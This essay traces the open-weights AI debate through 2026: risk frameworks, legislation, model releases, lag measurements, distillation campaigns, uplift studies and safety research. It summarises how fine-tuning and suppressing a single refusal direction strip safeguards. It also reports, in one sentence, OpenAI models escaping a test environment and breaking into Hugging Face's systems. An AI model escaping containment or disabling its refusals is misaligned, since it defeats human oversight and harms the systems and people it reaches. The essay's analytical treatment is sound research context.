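Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the statement but had a more definite position. He thought language models were far from human-level intelligence and that progress would be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes. He was more afraid of concentrated power. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants and did not want a handful of companies to control those assistants. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would entrench their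 companies.

LeCun's argument about power resembles one Hibbard made in 2008, and both depend on a gradual takeoff. LeCun and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, so a lack of expertise does not explain their disagreement.

Meta also had commercial reasons for openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not sell access to models. Meta could also use outsiders' improvements to Llama in its own products without hiring the people who made them. These reasons did not make the safety argument wrong, but they suggested that Meta might change its mind about openness if its business changed.

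### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues thought both sides were making claims without enough evidence. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

Their framework has six steps. One of the two examples they worked through was the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

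| Step | Their answer for finding software flaws, in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states use AI to find flaws they can exploit |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must guard against all of them |
| Assess existing defences | Defenders use similar tools first, reward people who report flaws and protect systems in layers |
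| Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model; the owner of a closed model might also miss such misuse, because looking for flaws is often legitimate |
| Consider new defences | Defenders can use AI to test their own software, and have better access to it than attackers do |
| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models will not dramatically change the balance |

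They concluded that the marginal risk was low. In their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they found the marginal risk considerable. Open image models had already caused clear harm, many could run on a phone or laptop, and users could easily get around the safeguards. A single verdict on whether open models are dangerous is therefore likely to be wrong for some uses.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. Those six had not shown that open models added danger, but that does not mean that releasing the models was safe. When evidence is missing, waiting is easier to reverse than releasing, but the framework does not settle which to choose. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. The paper also left out the possibility that AI itself might take over, which was the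 main concern for Yudkowsky and others.

The assumptions in the table's last row have since become much more doubtful, because AI is now far better at hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because users may later fine-tune the model to weaken its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance what changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation would help people prepare defences and judge the next release, but it could not undo the original release.

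### Washington waits and California vetoes a bill

President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study open weights. The NTIA, the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications, received 332 public comments. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

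Among other things, the NTIA wanted the government to measure the lag between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. If a dangerous capability appears in a closed model first, the lag is the time available to prepare. But the NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released a model with the capability. Its approach is reasonable as long as closed models stay ahead, but it would give no warning if a dangerous capability appeared in an open model first.

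California came closer to acting when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down. Open-source developers feared that this would make releasing weights illegal, because they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) answered that the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch."

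Other duties would have been harder to meet. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model, and altered copies of it, from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers also had to test how modifications, including the removal of safeguards, would change the risk, and could not release a model if the risk was unreasonable. A company planning to publish weights would in effect have had to assess the model without its safeguards.

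This was a sensible way to treat downloadable models because it matched how they can fail. The bill also applied a version of the marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get elsewhere. But developers could not know what a court would consider reasonable care, and this uncertainty alone might have discouraged some releases.

Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. Roll Call listed Google, Mozilla and eight Californian Democrats in Congress among the other opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) did not mention open models in his veto message. He objected that the bill could miss small but dangerous models because it regulated models by size and cost, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. Mowshowitz replied that people can quickly put a capable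 general model to any use, and that a developer cannot control that use after publishing the weights.

### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allowed almost any use, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

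No American rule on releasing weights could have prevented DeepSeek from releasing R1. Critics of openness had argued that American releases would help China catch up. Supporters could now reply that if American companies kept their models closed, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. R1 also illustrated the unilateralist's curse, since OpenAI's decision to keep o1 closed did not stop DeepSeek from giving away a similar model.

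Eleven days later, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would release some model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had said OpenAI had been wrong to be so open. OpenAI had a clear lead at that time. By the time Altman replied, a competitor had just given away a comparable model, so competition probably explains the change better than new evidence about safety does.

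In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2. Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI would be unable to withdraw the weights once they were public. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model as they feared an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They gave it access to a web browser for the biology training and had it practice hacking on security challenges.

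The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The altered model might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for going ahead.

This test was much better than checking whether the original model refused dangerous requests, because it accounted for fine-tuning and for the fact that released weights can't be recalled. But it showed only what OpenAI's researchers could get the model to do that summer, and attackers can keep trying for years with better methods and tools. OpenAI was also judging its own release. And because it compared gpt-oss with existing open models, the added risk looked smaller the more its competitors had already released.

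Meta, meanwhile, was becoming more cautious about open source. On 30 July 2025, six days before the gpt-oss release, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." This was a clear retreat from his 2024 essay, which had presented open source as necessary for a good future with AI. It was not a complete reversal, because he had said before that Meta might withhold a sufficiently dangerous model.

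Zuckerberg's explanation may be sincere, but Meta was also spending enormous sums on researchers and data centres to try to lead the field. The behaviour of DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta suggests that companies are more willing to give models away when they are trying to catch up than when they lead or expect to. If so, the best models will tend to stay closed even without regulation, and no one can rely on a company to keep its promise of openness once it succeeds.

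### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If fine-tuning can restore what a developer trained a model to withhold, one solution is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them worked at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and cleared every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small AI model could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data, using less than 1% of the computing used for training.

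The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter had no second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

They tested the models with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing at random would get 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer got 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they could not compare the answers. On questions unrelated to biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

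The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology for 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the full attack much better.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can build a lasting safeguard into a downloadable model, but there are several reasons for caution:

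- The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. Good data may be harder to get, since the test questions and documents had cost over $200,000 to produce.
- Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. Another technique, which scrambles a model's processing of such material, prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text.
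- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people.
- The models were small and less capable than others of their size.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, which worked no better than leaving the material out.

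The project also shows how differential progress can guide publication. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code so that others could use the protection, but withheld the documents that the filters had removed. They trained the models themselves, so their success is more direct support for open research than for releasing the most capable models. EleutherAI had argued since 2021 that safety research needs public access to large models, and the project was useful safety research by people outside the leading companies.

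### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described the model as approaching the performance of the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman avoided opposing a ban outright but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing."

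The next day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they are released, but thought defenders needed models as good as the attackers'.

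A recent break-in supported this last point. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack, so the company used open models on its own computers.

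Defenders sometimes need a model without someone else's restrictions, but they may not need everyone else to have it too. The Next Web described a programme in which Anthropic gives approved organisations early access to its cybersecurity models without releasing the weights. Such access would have helped Hugging Face only if Anthropic or another company had approved it before the attack.

Axios also noted that a company's business often predicts its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, but the letter did not commit any signatory to releasing a model.

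### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's published response that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing to stop criminals.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without releasing anything. His second was misuse, and he thought open models might be riskier here because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

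Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe had made the same argument, which is strongest where defenders must manufacture something instead of updating software.

Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that Anthropic's position on China was about which state should have powerful AI, "not a safety argument." This criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic sells models to the US government. But it does not apply to mandatory testing, which would cover Anthropic's own models.

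The main difficulty with Amodei's proposal is that an open model that fails the test is harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open model can rely only on protections that survive fine-tuning, which are still experimental. If most capable models soon have dangerous hacking abilities, a neutral test could come close to a ban on releasing the best open models. Amodei thought the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods might make open models safer.

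### Why most safety groups stayed out

Some supporters of the letter assumed that people worried about AI causing human extinction were behind the proposed ban. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had remained "quietly neutral", and that he knew of none that made open weights central to its campaigning. Some favoured policies that would restrict open models only as a side effect.

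Alexander was neutral too. He doubted that open weights could last, but thought campaigning for a ban would use up political goodwill and fail. He expected governments to act after the first serious attack. He thought people had to prepare for an AI takeover in advance because it might come without warning, but that crime would probably get worse gradually. He reasoned that AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, and that even a small attack would provoke a strong response. He acknowledged that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack first.

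He also does not address the problem of models that have already been released. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the attackers' model would still be on many people's computers. Waiting is safe only if the models released by then are not capable of something much worse.

Another reason for neutrality is the belief that closed models will determine what happens. The 2025 post on AI scenarios criticized well-known forecasts, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for barely mentioning open models. Its author asked why, if a model is frightening in 2028, an open model with the same abilities would be harmless a year later. Kokotajlo replied, without confidence, that much more powerful AIs would by then be able to find and stop anyone misusing it. His answer depends on a very fast takeoff. Open models matter more if takeoff is gradual, so people who expect that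 should worry more about misuse than Kokotajlo does, even though a gradual takeoff is also the main reason to think openness is safe.

### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open models. According to *The Record*, they found that American companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included DoorDash, which had signed the July letter, and Airbnb. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

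The chairs worried about depending on China, so they wanted more American open models. Their position did not address the danger that Seger and Bengio described, because a criminal can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one. It also changed the old argument about recruiting. In 2000, Yudkowsky had hoped that open source would attract volunteers to one project. By 2026, governments and companies were competing for programmers and customers, and a country that restricted its own open models risked losing both to another country.

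### Forecasts from these years

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023, quoted by Seger and colleagues: AI could substantially help people misuse biology within two to three years | Partly supported; in May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic training make such weapons |
| LeCun, 2023: language models are far from human-level intelligence | Increasingly doubtful; they now do long software tasks and have solved famous problems in mathematics |
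| The post on AI scenarios, 2025: Meta will keep releasing its models openly even as the risks increase | Zuckerberg qualified the commitment within months |
| Alexander, August 2026: the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year | The period ends in August 2027 |
| Alexander, August 2026: governments will ban open weights after a serious attack, before the damage becomes catastrophic | Untested |

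## How fast models and methods spread, and what harm followed

People arguing about open weights mostly had to guess how long a closed model stays ahead, what it costs to catch up, and how much harm a release does. By the end of 2026, researchers, companies and governments had measured some of this, though they had much better measurements of how long closed models stay ahead than of the harm from releases.

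### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and finding when a closed model first reached the score of the current best open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

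The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out, so an estimate made on a release date understates the usual lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this by calculating the lag for every day in a period and averaging. To allow for error in the scores, it treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. This gave an average of four months for January to May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher, so Scott Alexander's August 2026 estimate of about six months need not conflict with Epoch's.

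The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on a public index in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model similar to a closed one from December 2025, about six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro was larger. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind. CAISI (2026), which committed to its tests before seeing the results, used a wider set that included two private tests and put the model about eight months behind. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones, so the shortest estimates are probably too short.

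CAISI's method also shows how large a difference in ability a few months can represent. It assigns each AI model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 is right more than 90% of the time.

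The lag has been somewhat longer for hacking, the ability that worries governments most. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry later estimated the lag at six to seven months for Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A separate study by Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

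Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses METR's data on the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
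| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Hacking, open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's average rose slightly while AISI's fell. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but extrapolations like this have a poor record. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the trend in one index and found that the gap would close on the date in its title. Doubleword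 didn't believe this result, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

A test score is also a poor measure of whether people can use a model for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 despite the excitement in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By that standard, open models have caught up more than the lag suggests.

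The measurements count against both of the bolder forecasts. Goertzel hoped in 2016 that an open movement might overtake the large companies, but no open model has led on these broad measures, although closed developers have not pulled far ahead. EleutherAI argued in 2021 that withholding a model achieves almost nothing, but a delay of three to eight months can help if the people who protect computer systems use it to prepare, which is how AISI describes the lag. The delay is about as long as the four to seven months that OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2.

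The true lag could be longer because companies keep some of their best models private, and outsiders cannot include those in a comparison. If closed models improve twice as fast, a four-month lag also covers twice as much improvement.

The lag also depends on the developer most willing to release. In December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, while Moonshot's Kimi was 93 days behind. An American law against releasing weights would therefore have left the worldwide lag at 93 days, assuming Moonshot would have done as well without any American open models to learn from. With that assumption, this is good evidence for the unilateralist's curse.

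### Leaks, imitation and copying

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. By mid-March a Stanford team had turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600, by fine-tuning it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's closed models. The leak is strong evidence against sharing weights with a large group of trusted outsiders, which Meta had presented as a middle course, but much weaker evidence against keeping them on the developer's own machines, since nobody appears to have leaked the weights of GPT-4 or Claude.

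Methods have spread without a leak of that kind. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but kept the details and most of the reasoning text secret. DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later and released the weights of R1 130 days after o1-preview came out. Bostrom had predicted in 2011 that showing something is possible helps others repeat it, and this is probably the clearest case in AI. It also supports Hibbard's 2003 claim that nobody can keep an important algorithm secret for long.

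But DeepSeek may have had the output of American models to train on, as well as the idea. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other companies of building their models largely by training them on such output. The agencies called this the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

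The laboratories had been reporting such copying all year:

- Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.
- In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.
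- Anthropic later told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, as Lawfare reported. By September it was attributing over 151 million to Alibaba for May to July.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the copiers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

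It is much less clear how far copying explains the short lag. The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had copied to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Similarly, Moonshot is said to have trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which came out only about five weeks before K3. The agencies described the copied text as billions of tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Copied text must therefore have mattered mainly in the last stages of training, where, as Alpaca showed, a small number of good examples can change a model a great deal.

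Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in their accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the copying to argue for limits on chip exports. However, several companies and three government agencies describe the same pattern, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named researchers. It is reasonable to believe that the copying happened on a large scale, but also to doubt any precise claim about its effect.

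The lag during 2027 will be a better test of how much the Chinese companies relied on copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that new defences had cut the data copiers obtained by around 90 to 99%. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI reported that such attempts had succeeded 54% of the time in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If copying was the core of the Chinese companies' work and these defences hold, the lag should lengthen. If it stays at three or four months, the companies were relying more on their own research than the agencies thought.

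In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights. This approach gives a developer control over the weights, but competitors can still copy some of what a model does by learning from its answers. To prevent this completely, a company would have to keep its best models for internal use, which Apollo Research and Kokotajlo considered more dangerous.

Goertzel predicted in 2016 that employees would also carry methods between companies. This is plausible, since many people do move, for example from DeepMind to Anthropic. It is hard to confirm, because nobody has measured what they took with them and laboratories working on the same problems may reach the same answers independently.

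### Computing power

Hibbard's 2016 forecast that only a few institutions would have enough computing power fits the leading models well. Following the leaders takes much less, as Epoch's estimates of the calculations used in training show:

| Model | Released | Weights | Calculations in training | Epoch's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
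| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the computing power. It also scored far higher than the original GPT-4 with less than a third of the computing power. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the scores have the weaknesses of any public test, but the difference is large enough that it is probably real. Better methods explain part of it, and copying may explain some of the rest.

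DeepSeek's best-known cost estimate, $5.6 million to train V3, is misleading because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as the company openly said. DeepSeek reached the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip use by a rental price of $2 an hour. The American agencies added that it also left out the cost of the copied data, and Just Security argued that engineering alone did not explain the apparent efficiency of Chinese models. At the same price per calculation, Kimi K2.5's final run would have cost about $10 million. Thousands of companies could afford that, but very few have produced a comparable model, which suggests that the final run is a small part of the work required.

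The cost of computing made Alexander less afraid of open weights. But a company that can spend a tenth as much as the leaders on training may be only a few months behind them, so computing power protects a leader less than the cost of the leading models implies.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers got round the restrictions partly by renting chips in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 a new rule required licences for much of that business. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

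A rough calculation shows how that would affect the lag. If a developer's model is *L* months behind at release and its next model comes *T* months later, the average lag between releases is *L* + *T*/2. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind at release. With that starting lag, the average would be five months if releases came every six months and eight if they came yearly. Chip rules might therefore delay open models more than American rules about releasing weights would. But other developers could fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases, and a company that wants the rule relaxed or wants investors to help it buy chips has an incentive to slant its account of the delay.

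The past effects of the chip limits are hard to isolate. Anthropic argues that people are wrong to take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the limits failed, because much of that progress came from copying, which itself needs advanced chips. This may be true, but it makes the limits difficult to test, because the argument is equally consistent with a short lag and a long one. Measuring the limits' effect would require knowing how Chinese developers would have done with free access to both chips and American models.

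### What people did with the models

Most of the detailed evidence about misuse concerns closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, and attempts to get help with conventional and biological weapons. In one case, a group linked to the Russian state planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to write more natural and engaging messages to their victims.

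Owners of closed models can refuse requests and monitor how the models are used. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned about other covert operations because the same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on them.

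Reported cases don't show that people misuse closed models more than open ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI can read what their customers ask for, whereas nobody can see what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. Misuse of an open model might be recorded only after an attack, and only if investigators could tell which model the attacker had used. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable ones and not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often people misuse its models.

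Image models are an exception, because their output is evidence of the harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined a month of posts on one forum and found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse that were illegal in Britain. It believed offenders mainly used open-source image generators. This is serious, well-documented harm from open weights, and it confirms what Kapoor and colleagues concluded about images.

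For language models, tests of ability have to substitute for records of harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network without active defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results are less dramatic than Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which reported that K3 had beaten the leading American models at one kind of programming.

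The next few months were more worrying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

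Critics of open weights were therefore right that dangerous abilities would reach downloadable models within months and that safeguards would not hold. They have much less evidence for the scale of harm they feared. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an AI model, open or closed. This partly supports advocates of openness, but the most capable hacking models have been downloadable for only a few months, and the closed models that alarmed AISI in April 2026 were still well ahead of Kimi K3 in July.

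### Whether AI helps a novice

Uplift studies are meant to measure danger before an attack happens. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as web searches, then compare how well each group does. This is the most direct test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study of whether GPT-4 helps people answer questions about creating a biological threat. It tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Judges scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

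Anthropic found a larger effect when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. People using the model scored 63% on a written plan, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The groups were small, and a good plan does not mean its author could carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a stronger test, because participants had to do the laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and about five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the central sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range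 from 0.74 to 2.62.

So AI in mid-2025 probably did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, though it may have helped somewhat. All three studies used closed models, but their results are also informative about open ones, because by early 2026 anyone could download a model with similar scores on general tests. The results support the view that releases up to then added little biological risk. They provide almost no evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained biologists who want to do harm and need help with only one difficult step.

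### Research that needed the weights

The benefit that safety advocates most often claim for open weights is research by outsiders. AISI says that some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to the weights, but it gives no figures. There does not seem to be a reliable count of such studies, though individual examples are easy to find.

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released first, in 2019, became a standard subject for interpretability research. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) explained how it predicts which person's name should complete a sentence, and traced the behaviour to 26 of its internal components. EleutherAI's Pythia project (2023) released 16 models, with 154 snapshots of each from different points in training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. This was unusually open; when Mozilla examined 16 notable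 releases in 2026, it found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Some of this research helps attackers too. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that one simple pattern in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused a request. Suppressing the pattern removed most refusals and left the model nearly as capable. The paper showed developers how fragile their safeguards were, but it also gave people who wanted to remove those safeguards a method that needs little compute. The finding did little harm to closed models because their users cannot access the internal activity.

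EleutherAI predicted that open weights would produce useful safety research, and they clearly have. It is harder to say how much of that research would have happened without them, since the companies also study their own models and could let outsiders examine them under supervision. Much of the best-known outside work used models far less capable than the best of the time. Releasing the weights a year late would have hindered that work little, but it would have hurt researchers who study problems that appear only in the most capable models.
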